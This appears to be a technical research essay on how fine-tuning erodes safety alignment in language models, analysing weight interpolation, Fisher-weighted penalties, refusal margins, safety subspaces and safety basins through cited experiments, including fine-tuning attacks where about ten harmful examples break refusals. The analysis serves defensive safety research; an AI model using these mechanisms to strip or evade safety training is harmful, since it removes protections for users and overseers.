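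Interpolation undoes a fraction 1 − λ of the parameter change from fine-tuning, whatever n is. The damage can still grow with n, because larger datasets usually mean longer training, which moves θ_T further away. A plot of raw ASR against n would therefore mix the effect of a larger parameter change with the effect of weaker shrinkage. A more useful measure is the damage to the averaged or penalised model divided by the damage to θ_T at the same n. As n grows, this ratio should stay level under a fixed λ and rise toward 1 under a fixed τ.

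If the prior comes from safety training, more safety data should also make it stronger. *LoX* (2025) aligned models with different amounts of data and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 33 percent for the model aligned with 22,500 examples and 15 percent for the one aligned with 65,600. This matches the predicted direction, but ordinary fine-tuning does not penalise distance from the aligned weights θ_A, so the extra safety data could act only through the starting weights.

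In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models on safe answers for varying numbers of steps, then on unsafe ones. Safety fell quickly to its original level however long the first stage had lasted. Two differences may explain why this conflicts with the *LoX* result. Huang, Chen and Dong varied the number of training steps, while *LoX* varied the number of examples. They also used unsafe answers, which are far more direct evidence against refusing than the maths problems in *LoX*. Nobody has run the two designs side by side.

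*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises a theory by Ji and colleagues that fine-tuned models revert toward the behaviour they learned in pre-training. If the theory is right, a Gaussian prior centred on θ_A would not capture this effect, because it penalises a move back toward the pre-trained model exactly as much as an equally long move in a comparable direction.

### The λ² law

Suppose the task loss is quadratic with its minimum at θ_T, and the safety loss is quadratic with its minimum at θ_A. With d = θ_T − θ_A as before, full fine-tuning improves the task loss by ½dᵀHd and damages safety by ½dᵀFd. The interpolated model is still (1 − λ)d away from θ_T and has moved λd away from θ_A, so it keeps

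1 − (1 − λ)² of the task gain and λ² of the safety damage.

| λ | Task gain kept | Safety damage kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 81% |

H, F and n all cancel, so every combination of model, dataset and safety test should fall on this one curve. This makes the law easy to refute if it is wrong.

The quadratic picture also explains why averaging can appear to reduce safety damage with almost no loss of task performance. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 0.9 gives up 1 percent of the task gain and removes 19 percent of the damage. These numbers require no Bayesian assumption, because any two quadratic losses with different minima produce them. An experiment that confirms the λ² law therefore supports the quadratic picture but provides little evidence about whether interpolation acts as a prior.

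How damage scales with λ depends on the safety measure. The KL divergence from the aligned model is lowest at θ_A, so it has no linear term there. A refusal rate may have one, because the aligned model may not have the best possible refusal rate. If the damage is mostly linear in λ, averaging halfway leaves half of it. On a log-log plot, damage against λ should have a slope of 2 under the quadratic law and 1 in the linear case.

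A model that has become very confident in its training answers should keep more on the task side than the law predicts, as the one-weight model did.

### Letting the data choose λ

So far λ has been a number that someone picks. Statisticians can estimate it with a method named after Charles Stein, which starts from the fact that a fitted estimate contains noise as well as signal. *Model averaging* (Peng, 2023) connects this method to averaging in linear regression. The candidate models are nested, meaning that each contains all the predictors of the one before. Averaging their estimates multiplies the contribution of each additional block of predictors by a factor between 0 and 1.

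For one block of k predictors, let μ be the true contribution, y the observed one and σ² the noise variance of a single observation. Keeping a fraction λ of y gives an expected squared error of

(1 − λ)²‖μ‖² + λ²kσ²

The first term is the cost of discarding signal and the second the cost of keeping noise. The best λ is ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + kσ²). Nobody knows μ, but ‖y‖² exceeds ‖μ‖² by kσ² on average, which suggests the estimate

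λ = max(0, 1 − kσ²/‖y‖²)

This is the positive-part Stein factor. It shrinks the estimate strongly when the observed change is barely larger than noise would produce, and hardly at all when the change is much larger. Peng shows that a standard averaging method, which picks its weights by minimising an estimate of prediction error, solves the same problem with the added restriction that the factors may not increase from one block to the next.

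In fine-tuning, θ_A corresponds to the smaller model and θ_T to the larger one, and a single λ treats all the weights as one block. Using a separate λ for each layer would be closer to Peng's procedure. The theorems do not carry over, because they assume linear regression with known noise and no more predictors than observations.

Peng's criterion measures error on the task and nothing else. To see what that omits, let s be the task improvement that an unlimited dataset would offer, v/n the extra task loss from noise in θ_T, and S the safety damage that θ_T does. Let w be the price the provider puts on a unit of that damage. If all the losses are quadratic, the expected cost per query is, up to constants,

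(1 − λ)²s + λ²(v/n + wS)

and the best choice is

λ = s/(s + v/n + wS)

Choosing λ by task validation amounts to setting w = 0. With s = 1, v = 25 and wS = 0.5, task validation gives λ = 0.80 at n = 100, while the full formula gives 0.57. At n = 10,000, the two values are 0.998 and 0.67. As n grows, the λ chosen by task validation approaches 1, no matter how dangerous θ_T is.

The formula also justifies a fixed λ, which treating λ as a prior did not. Noise shrinks as n grows, so a correction for noise should fade, but a larger dataset does not make an unsafe answer less harmful. The limit s/(s + wS) is independent of n but still depends on w, which expresses a preference and cannot be estimated from any amount of task data.

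Accuracy on the fine-tuning task can reveal little about how a model performs on other data, as an experiment with image models shows. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, to classify the ImageNet photographs. The fine-tuned network scored 86.2 percent on ImageNet and the halfway average scored 86.8 percent. On five altered versions of the test, such as sketches and unusual photographs, they scored 68.6 and 76.9 percent. Someone comparing the two on a validation set of ordinary ImageNet pictures would have seen the 0.6-point difference but not the 8.3-point one. Accuracy on sketches doesn't measure safety, but Farn and colleagues chose λ for language models the same way, by accuracy on a validation set from the fine-tuning task.

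### Tasks that lie far from the aligned model

A prior that protects safety can also stop the model from learning. Suppose a task requires a move of length D along a direction of curvature h, and the customer will accept a task loss of at most ε above the minimum. Under the equal-strength prior, this requires

n ≥ (τ/h) × (D√(h/2ε) − 1)

With τ = 10, h = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, a task at distance 1 needs about 1,200 examples and a task at distance 10 needs about 21,400. The model can learn both given enough data, but a customer who has the distant task and a small dataset gets a model that is safe but not very useful.

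More data do not help interpolation in this case, because the remaining loss is (1 − λ)² × ½hD² at every n, so the provider has to raise λ. For the task at distance 1, λ = 0.55 is enough, which leaves 31 percent of the safety damage. For the task at distance 10, λ must be at least 0.955, which leaves 91 percent. Averaging therefore protects safety less as tasks change the model more, and it gives almost no protection for customers whose tasks change it most.

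### Merging models as combining posteriors

Work on model merging, which combines several fine-tuned networks into one, offers other Bayesian readings of interpolation besides the g-prior. Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, represents each network by a distribution over weights and merges networks by multiplying and dividing the distributions. For one aligned and one fine-tuned model, the rule becomes

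q(θ) ∝ q_A(θ)^(1−λ) × q_T(θ)^λ

If q_A and q_T are bell curves of the same width in every direction, the result peaks at (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_T, which is weight interpolation. Khan shows that plain averaging also drops correction terms that measure how far each true loss departs from the shape implied by its bell curve, so the merged model generally differs from one trained on all the data together.

Equal widths would mean that the safety data and the task data determine every weight equally well, which is hard to believe. If the aligned model's curve has precision cF and the fine-tuned model's has precision nH, the product of the two peaks at

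(cF + nH)⁻¹(cFθ_A + nHθ_T)

*Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) derives this type of precision-weighted average by maximizing a joint Gaussian likelihood. Fisher merging is based on the same principle and weights each model by its Fisher information. The formula is also identical to the elastic weight consolidation estimate. If the loss is quadratic, a provider could therefore get the same protection by merging the models after the customer's job has finished, given both sets of weights and an estimate of the curvature for each.

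Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, start from a different assumption, namely that fine-tuning already included a prior of precision H₀ around the starting model. They ask what training on several datasets at once would have given, with each dataset's loss multiplied by a factor α. For one dataset their answer is

θ_A + α(H₀ + αnH)⁻¹(H₀ + nH)d

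They prove that this is the MAP estimate when a quadratic approximation replaces the task loss. If nH is negligible compared with H₀, the expression reduces to θ_A + αd. On this reading, λ scales down the weight of the data, so λ = 0.5 approximates fine-tuning with every example at half weight.

Interpolating halfway is a good approximation to giving each example half weight only where the data are weak compared with the prior. With H₀ = 10 in every direction and n = 100, half weight would keep 52 percent of θ_T's move along a direction of curvature 0.01 and 92 percent along a direction of curvature 1, while interpolation keeps 50 percent along both.

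Their experiments suggest that correcting for curvature improves accuracy, though perhaps not by much once λ is tuned. They merged four sentiment-classification tasks into RoBERTa, a language model they had already trained on film reviews. Average accuracy was 91.8 percent when they added the weight changes at full strength, 94.5 percent with the corrected formula, and 95.0 percent when they trained on all the data together. But plain addition reached 94.4 percent when they tuned the scaling factor λ on the test data. All five datasets concern sentiment, so their curvatures may be similar, in which case correcting each direction separately would help little.

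A test closer to safety had a similar outcome. Daheim and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change from the original weights. Plain subtraction reduced toxic outputs from 15.4 percent to 13.1 percent, and subtraction with the correction reduced them to 12.8 percent. The correction helped fluency more clearly. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text worse, rose from 24.9 to 30.3 with plain subtraction but only to 26.9 with the correction.

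### Why averaging weights is not Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging sounds like the same procedure, but it keeps the models separate and averages their predictions. With only θ_A and θ_T as candidates and D standing for the data, it gives

p(y | x, D) = P(θ_A | D) p_A(y | x) + P(θ_T | D) p_T(y | x)

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its posterior probability, so the data determine the weights and nobody has to choose a λ. The weights rarely stay close to one half. Suppose the two models are equally plausible at first, and θ_T gives each held-out task answer a log probability 0.1 nats higher than the aligned model does (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). After 100 such answers, the odds favour θ_T by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to one, and the average is almost identical to θ_T. Bayesian model averaging on task data would therefore effectively discard the aligned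 model.

Interpolation combines predictions in another way, which shows up in the logits, the scores that a network computes for each possible next word before turning them into probabilities. Write z(x; θ) for the logits. If they change linearly between the two models, then

z(x; θ(λ)) = (1 − λ) z(x; θ_A) + λ z(x; θ_T)

Wortsman and colleagues prove this in a few lines, and point out that it holds exactly when fine-tuning changes only a linear last layer. Otherwise it is a first-order approximation, and *Rewarded soups* (2023) states it for models that remain close together. The leading error is proportional to λ(1 − λ) and to the square of the distance between the models, so it is worst at λ = 0.5. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, averaging logits multiplies probabilities:

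p_λ(y | x) ∝ p_A(y | x)^(1−λ) × p_T(y | x)^λ

This is a geometric mixture, so an answer stays likely only if both models give it a reasonably high probability, whereas in Bayesian model averaging a high probability from one model can be enough.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the pair of networks. Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on positive and on negative film reviews. They then steered the original model along the difference between the two fine-tuned models, once in weights and once in logits. For steering strengths between 0 and 1, the two methods produced almost identical sentiment and perplexity curves. Those curves average over many generated texts, so the methods could still disagree on single prompts.

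*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case, in which image networks were trained from different random starting points and the neurons of one network were reordered to match the other. Accuracy rose slightly near either endpoint and fell toward the middle. Combining weight mixing with logit mixing beat logit mixing alone, so the two are not the same operation. A fine-tuned model shares its starting point with θ_A, so it should behave more like the GPT-2 pair, but a long enough run could move it out of the linear range.

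### Refusal margins

The refusal margin on a harmful request is the log odds that the model refuses rather than complies, ignoring other replies. If interpolation averages the two models' logits, with weight λ on the fine-tuned model, it averages their margins in the same way. For example, if the margin is +6 before fine-tuning and −2 after it, the interpolated model has a margin of 6 − 8λ.

| λ | Refusal margin | Refusal probability, interpolated weights | Refusal probability, averaged predictions |
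|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | +4 | 98% | 78% |
| 0.5 | +2 | 88% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 50% | 34% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 12% |

Halfway interpolation refuses 88 percent of the time, while an equal average of the two models' predictions refuses 56 percent of the time. If the model always gives its most probable reply, as in the tests by Qi and colleagues, it refuses when λ is below 0.75 and complies when λ is above it. The score for this request therefore jumps at 0.75, even though the weights and the margin change smoothly.

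In general, if the margin is positive before fine-tuning (m_A) and negative after it (m_T), the flip happens at λ = m_A/(m_A − m_T). Different requests have different margins, so ASR over a large test set may still rise gradually. It should jump only if many requests flip at nearly the same λ. A higher starting margin moves the flip to a larger λ or prevents it. If m_A were 10 and fine-tuning removed the same 8 units, the model would refuse at every λ. This is one way more safety training could have helped in *LoX*.

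Huang and colleagues prove a more general version of the same effect for language models. A small change in logits changes the probability p of an eventual aligned answer in proportion to p(1 − p). A drop of 0.1 in the margin lowers the refusal probability by 2.5 percentage points when the margin is 0, where refusal has a probability of one half, and by about 0.025 points when the margin is 6. Safety can therefore appear unchanged through much of a fine-tuning run and then fail quickly.

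The λ² law also fails when margins are large, but the error favours the provider. In the example above, the KL divergence from the aligned model at λ = 0.5 is 5 percent of its value at λ = 1, rather than the 25 percent the law predicts. The curvature p(1 − p) is tiny at θ_A and grows along the path, so most of the divergence accumulates in the last part of the path.

### Two hypotheses and a change of belief

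The remaining kind of prior concerns what sort of assistant the model portrays. Reduce it to two hypotheses, "refuse harmful requests" and "comply with everything". Each training example multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities that they give to the target answer. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so if each example favours compliance by c nats,

log odds of refusing after n examples = log prior odds − nc

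and belief flips at n = log prior odds / c.

If the prior odds against "comply with everything" are a million to one, or 13.8 nats, and c = 2, its probability is 2 percent after five examples, 14 percent after six, 55 percent after seven and 90 percent after eight. Making the prior ten times stronger adds 2.3 nats, which little more than one extra example overcomes. With a bell-curve prior, the estimate instead moves most with the first few observations and then slows down. *Beyond Safe Data* notes that as few as ten harmful examples have been enough to break a model's safety training. That is the same order of magnitude as in this calculation, but the prior odds and c used here are invented, and a real test would have to measure c.

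In this model, if interpolating the weights also interpolates the log odds, fine-tuning on n examples shifts the log odds by λnc instead of nc. Halving λ therefore doubles the number of examples needed for the flip, which would come after about 14 examples at λ = 0.5. Training for several passes has the opposite effect, because each pass can count the same evidence again, which Bayes' rule does not allow.

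When both hypotheses predict the data equally well, c is zero and no number of examples should change belief. But if c is even 0.001 nats per example, belief would flip after about 13,800 examples. Ordinary instruction data, in which the assistant always complies, may well favor one hypothesis by that much.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of model in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, using examples in the prompt, which leave the weights unchanged. They fitted a formula with a prior over tasks and a probability for each example under each task. They trained small networks on five artificial sources of text and then fine-tuned them on one. Past a certain amount of fine-tuning, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that source, and larger networks needed more fine-tuning before this happened. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning had lowered the prior on unsafe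 behaviour, but enough unsafe examples in the prompt still brought the behaviour back.

Non-Bayesian formulas fit about as well as the Bayesian one, which weakens the fits as evidence that language models are Bayesian learners. Across seven real models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law. In the small networks, however, the Bayesian formula had the lowest error when extrapolating from the first 5 percent of each curve. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

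Two results from Huang and colleagues count against the simplest two-hypothesis model. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset unrelated to safety, and safety still declined. It declined faster when the earlier safety data had been narrow, for example when every refusal followed one template. The model could explain the decline if the Alpaca data slightly favored the less safe hypothesis, but a single number for the odds can't explain the effect of narrowness.

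Huang and colleagues trained models toward safety, reversed the training, and then repeated the safety training from checkpoints with matching safety scores. Models that had a longer first round of safety training relearned faster. If only the log odds mattered, models with equal scores should have relearned at the same speed. Fine-tuning must therefore have a lasting effect on something other than the log odds, such as what each hypothesis predicts.

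### Five predictions

1. **Fading with n.** Under a penalty of fixed strength τ, the penalised model's share of θ_T's safety damage rises toward 100 percent as n grows, and it rises first along the directions of high task curvature. Under a fixed λ the share does not depend on n. A penalty of fixed strength that protected equally well at 100 and at 100,000 examples would refute the first part, provided that the task loss determined the weights at both sizes.

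2. **The λ² law.** Measured as a divergence from the aligned model, the damage at λ = 0.5 is about a quarter of the damage at λ = 1, and the averaged model keeps about three quarters of the task gain. Confident refusals and confident task answers should both do better than this. A halfway model that retains half the damage would count against the law.

3. **Thresholds.** Each harmful request flips from refusal to compliance near λ = m_A/(m_A − m_T), which a researcher can compute from the two endpoint models before testing any average. With harmful training data, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the prior odds and doubles when λ is halved. Data that favour neither hypothesis cause no flip. Flip points unrelated to the endpoint margins would refute the geometric-mixture account.

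4. **Overlap between H and F.** When the two curvatures are proportional along the fine-tuning move, no quadratic penalty centred on θ_A beats interpolation at the same task loss. The less they overlap, the more a Fisher-weighted penalty or merge should gain. If the gain were just as large for tasks that resemble safety prompts as for tasks that share nothing with them, curvature would not be the reason for it.

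5. **Failure on distant tasks.** A prior strong enough to preserve safety should hold back learning most on tasks that need large moves along flat directions, and the examples required should grow roughly in proportion to the distance. Interpolation should need λ close to 1 on those tasks and so protect little. A model held tightly near θ_A that learned distant tasks as well as nearby ones, from equally small datasets, would contradict this.

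## Measurements of where safety sits in the weights

Fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can change the safety curvature F more than tenfold in parts of a model, but the λ² law and the Fisher-weighted prior both treat F as roughly fixed. The Fisher-weighted prior improves on interpolation only where F differs from the task curvature H, and most published measurements of that difference use proxies for F, H or both.

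### How training can bend toward safety directions

Springer and colleagues try to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data often damages safety. The damage is puzzling if F is large in only a few of a model's billions of directions. A random step of length s in a space of N weights would then have an expected safety loss of s²Tr(F)/(2N), where Tr(F) is the sum of F's eigenvalues, and dividing by N makes this tiny. They propose that training can curve toward the safety directions even if it starts at right angles to them.

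Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ_A, H the curvature of that loss at the same point, and P the projection onto the few directions where F is large. Their "alignment instability condition" has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: F has a few large eigenvalues, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: the first gradient almost misses the safety directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
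3. Curvature coupling: the task curvature turns the gradient toward the safety directions, so ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the weights after time t are

θ(t) − θ_A = −tg + ½t²Hg + O(t³),

where O(t³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as t³. The first term contributes almost nothing along the safety directions, because g nearly misses them. The second term does contribute, so the drift into those directions grows as t². The safety loss ½ΔθᵀFΔθ is quadratic in the drift and therefore grows as t⁴, at a rate of about γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

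Curvature coupling requires H and F to have different principal directions. If their principal directions were the same, H would only rescale the gradient along each one, so a gradient with no component along the safety directions would never gain one.

In an invented example with two weights, safety depends only on the first, with curvature 1. The task loss is quadratic, with curvature 1 in each weight and a cross term of 0.5. The initial gradient has length 1 and points entirely along the second weight, but the cross term still moves the first weight, by about 0.25t² at the start. The damage to safety grows 14-fold as t goes from 0.1 to 0.2, 5.5-fold from 1 to 2, and 2.8-fold from 2 to 4. It then levels off at 0.222, the damage at θ_T.

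The t⁴ law is an argument against defences that remove the safety component from the first gradient and never check for it again. It doesn't count against a fixed Gaussian prior, because F and H never change in this example. Elastic weight consolidation with strength c = 9n keeps 79 percent of the task gain here and leaves 0.6 percent of the safety damage, while interpolation that keeps the same task gain leaves 29 percent.

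### Is the damage inevitable?

Springer and colleagues call the damage "structurally inevitable" when the three conditions hold. Their proof supports a weaker claim.

The lower bound on the drift is ½γt² − εt − O(t³). The sum of the first two terms is positive only after t = 2ε/γ, but the bound holds only up to an unspecified time t₀, which is not guaranteed to be later than 2ε/γ. If F's leading directions rotate during training, another term proportional to t² is subtracted, and the bound can be positive only if the coupling is large enough to exceed the effect of the rotation.

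The step from drift to damage has a larger gap. The bound on safety loss subtracts a remainder of order t³, which is larger than the t⁴ term when t is small. The bound can therefore be negative at the start of training, where the expansion is most accurate. This may be repairable, because the safety loss is a KL divergence and can't be negative, so the t³ term must vanish if safety is exactly flat along g. But other terms of order t⁴ would remain, and they could partly cancel the t⁴ term in the law.

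A lower bound on the damage early in training also doesn't guarantee any minimum damage at the end. In the two-weight example, with a weaker cross term, the damage would still grow as t⁴ at first but then level off at a harmless value. The damage from a real task depends on γ, which nobody has measured for a language model. Springer and colleagues describe the computation needed to measure it as prohibitive.

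They have shown that a harmless first gradient does not guarantee a harmless fine-tuning run. This is useful, but it is far from showing that harm is inevitable.

### The overlap score

Their experiments test the low-rank condition and then whether F predicts harm. To estimate F, they took gradients on 100 safe completions from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe answers. They treated each weight matrix separately and compressed each of its gradients to 4,096 numbers by random projection. In every layer, a few eigenvalues dominated. Some of this concentration is guaranteed, because a matrix made from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096. The evidence for the low-rank condition is the steep decline within those 100.

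They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. For each weight matrix they computed an overlap score,

(RΔW)ᵀF(RΔW),

where ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made and R is the random projection. Apart from a factor of ½, this is the quadratic estimate of the safety loss. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

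| Fine-tuning data | Full, Qwen | Full, LLaMA | LoRA, Qwen | LoRA, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 chosen to damage safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
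| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests, answered | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but they detected no damage in two of their runs. LLaMA's harmfulness score was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either summaries or maths. The difference of 0.01 is noise.

Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. Both kinds of bad advice scored about the same as the openly harmful data. The chosen Alpaca examples had overlap close to that of the benign sets, although they made both models much more harmful. Springer and colleagues describe the benign datasets as having low overlap, but Qwen reached 3.42 after fine-tuning on the maths problems, not far below its level after the bad advice. The score seems more useful for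 distinguishing types of dataset than for ranking them by harm.

The score had no clear relation to harm under LoRA. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights that F at θ_A doesn't cover, or that it strengthens curvature effects that the score misses, but they tested neither explanation. A Fisher-weighted prior measured at θ_A therefore has some support for full fine-tuning and almost none for LoRA.

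The score also depends on ΔW, so a provider can compute it only after fine-tuning has finished. The provider can then use it to help choose λ for an average, but not to reject a dataset before fine-tuning on it.

### Directions that serve both safety and usefulness

A way to find safety directions with less compute is to look at how safety training changed the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted the base model's weights from those of either the aligned model or a base model trained only on safe answers, and took the leading singular directions of the difference as a candidate "safety subspace".

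Next they fine-tuned on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful answers and kept only the part of the update inside the subspace. The subspace held the same fraction of both updates, and no more than random directions did, whereas a subspace specific to safety should have held more of the harmful one. Per unit of movement, the leading directions had more effect than random ones on both harmfulness and maths accuracy. The extra effect on harmfulness was sometimes small. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness with the leading directions and about 3.55 with random ones. The smallest Qwen model scored 1.90 with the leading directions, between its two random controls.

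They also made one in five examples in the maths data harmful, and deleted the part of the update that lay inside the subspace. Harmfulness fell, but maths accuracy also fell, and faster than when they deleted random directions. When they compared the leading directions of the useful, harmful and safety updates, the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair.

These results weaken the case for any prior that is tight along the directions in which alignment moved the weights and loose elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about F itself, because safety training may have moved the weights a long way in directions where safety is not very sensitive. If F and H turn out to be just as entangled, plain interpolation between the weights loses little, because it is the best quadratic method when F and H are proportional.

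Results from Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, suggest that the choice of coordinates matters. They took a safety-tuned Llama 2 7B, froze the individual weights most relevant to safety and fine-tuned the rest. The attack score, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 with 10 percent of the weights frozen and 18.4 with half frozen.

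Kim and colleagues then rotated each weight matrix so that its axes matched the patterns of activity that harmful prompts and refusals produce inside the network. Freezing 10 percent of the coordinates in this rotated space brought the score down to 14.7. Freezing a coordinate is equivalent to giving it a prior with infinite precision, so the result counts against the diagonal priors that elastic weight consolidation usually uses and favours priors defined over combinations of weights. The rotation was built once, before fine-tuning, so a fixed set of directions can give real protection even if it isn't perfectly up to date.

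### Safety basins

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights of four aligned models and measured the attack success rate (ASR) as the noise grew. ASR stayed near its original level over a wide range of noise, then rose abruptly. They called the flat region a "safety basin". Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples moved the weights out of the basin, while adding 100 safe examples to the same data kept them inside.

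VISAGE is a model's average safety margin under random perturbations of its weights, and it is meant to forecast how well the model will withstand fine-tuning. The evidence that it does so is thin. Llama 2 had a higher VISAGE score than Vicuna, 85 against 73, but after fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples both had lost nearly all their safety, with attack success rates of 85 percent for Llama 2 and 89 percent for Vicuna.

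*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the difference between a flat basin with a sharp edge and a quadratic bowl to the scoring method. Chen and colleagues found basins for safety, maths, coding and general knowledge when they marked each answer right or wrong, but a smooth surface when they measured the probability of the answers. This is the threshold effect expected from refusal margins. They doubt that thresholds explain everything, because models inside the basin often reworded their answers and still got them right.

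They also show how much the direction matters. With 99 percent confidence, more than 90 percent of random directions kept Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at the noise level they tested. When they searched for the worst direction instead, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they tried. Fine-tuning fell in between:

- Along the path to an official later version of the same model, the landscape looked like a random direction.
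- Along the path to a model trained on Alpaca, the basin was narrower and its sides were steeper.
- Along the path to a model trained for 10 steps on harmful data, safety failed quickly while maths and coding held up.

These results fit a low-rank F. A random direction has almost no component along the few steep directions, so adding random noise to the weights measures the average curvature, Tr(F)/N, and reveals little about the curvature in the direction that training on a particular dataset will move them. The prior that is equally strong in all directions has to be strong enough for the steep ones, so it is needlessly strong in nearly all the others.

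Chen and colleagues prove a safety guarantee that depends only on how far fine-tuning moves the weights, which they acknowledge is loose. For a Qwen2.5-7B that scores 0.9 on safety under random noise of size 0.003 per weight, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once fine-tuning has moved the weights a total distance of 0.004. The random noise itself typically moves them about 250. A prior tight enough to enforce the guarantee would stop the model from learning anything.

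Larger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5-32B's was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's, and the 0.5B model hardly had one. A given τ could therefore protect larger models better, but only if fine-tuning moves their weights no further than it moves those of smaller models.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, looked for a direction in which the weights can move without losing safety. Llama 2 7B stayed safe after large moves along the line from the base model to the aligned one, but not after small moves along a harmful update. They therefore penalised only the part of an update at right angles to that line. This penalty is a Gaussian prior with zero precision along the alignment direction and equal precision in every other direction. With 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful, the penalty cut the share of harmful answers from 17.6 to 4.0 percent without lowering task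 accuracy.

It is less clear that the penalty's benefit comes from the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful updates are nearly orthogonal to this direction, with a cosine of 0.0006, but random directions had a cosine of only 0.008, since almost any two directions in a space this large are nearly orthogonal. The penalty therefore applies to most of the changes training makes, and much of its benefit may come from the general pull toward θ_A.

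The result doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, because it comes from a much narrower test. That test was to move further along the one path that safety training took, while Ponkshe and colleagues kept everything inside the span of many leading directions, including combinations that safety training never produced.

### Safety knowledge that no longer reaches the output

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning leaves a model's knowledge about harmful requests intact but breaks the link between that knowledge and the reply. They measured the Fisher information on refusals and on science questions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model before safety training, after it, and after further training on 100 Alpaca examples.

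Safety was more concentrated than science knowledge. On average, the largest eigenvalue made up 49 percent of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27 percent for science. Safety training had cut the largest safety eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Training on the 100 Alpaca examples then raised the largest safety eigenvalue 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, while the middle layers became even flatter. In a model trained on science questions, the same Alpaca training raised the corresponding science eigenvalue only 1.2-fold.

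Some of the rise may occur because the model became less confident in refusing. Guo and colleagues computed gradients on refusal text. In a model with only two possible replies, the Fisher information computed this way is the square of the probability of not refusing, so a drop in the refusal rate from 99.9 to 99.7 percent would raise it ninefold. But lower confidence alone should raise the curvature in every layer, and the curvature fell in the middle layers.

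To find where refusal breaks, researchers ran the aligned and damaged models on the same harmful prompts and copied internal activity from the aligned model into the damaged one. Copying the last layer's activity at the start of the reply restored 96.9 percent of the refusal margin. This is weaker evidence about where refusal breaks than it seems, because that activity feeds almost directly into the choice of the next word. Copying it should restore refusal wherever the damage arose.

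The recovery experiments are more convincing. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, training on ten safety examples brought ASR back to 0 percent. In the model with the most safety training, starting each reply with an apology cut ASR from 59.6 to 2.1 percent with no change to the weights. A few words can't teach a model which requests are harmful, so most of that knowledge must have survived. In a model with less safety training, the same apology left ASR at 35 percent, so the damage there may not be limited to how replies begin.

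For a fixed Gaussian prior, the changing curvature is a bigger problem than the t⁴ law. If a trainer measures F at θ_A, where refusals are confident and the curvature is low, the penalty can be about 11 times too weak in the last layer after 100 examples. Measuring F before safety training would give values about 100 times too high in most layers. A KL penalty on safety prompts avoids both errors because the trainer recomputes the divergence at the current weights. Interpolation uses no estimate of F. If the curvature rises along the path from θ_A to θ_T, interpolation should do better than the λ² law predicts, as it does when refusal margins are large.

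### Re-estimating the prior as training goes on

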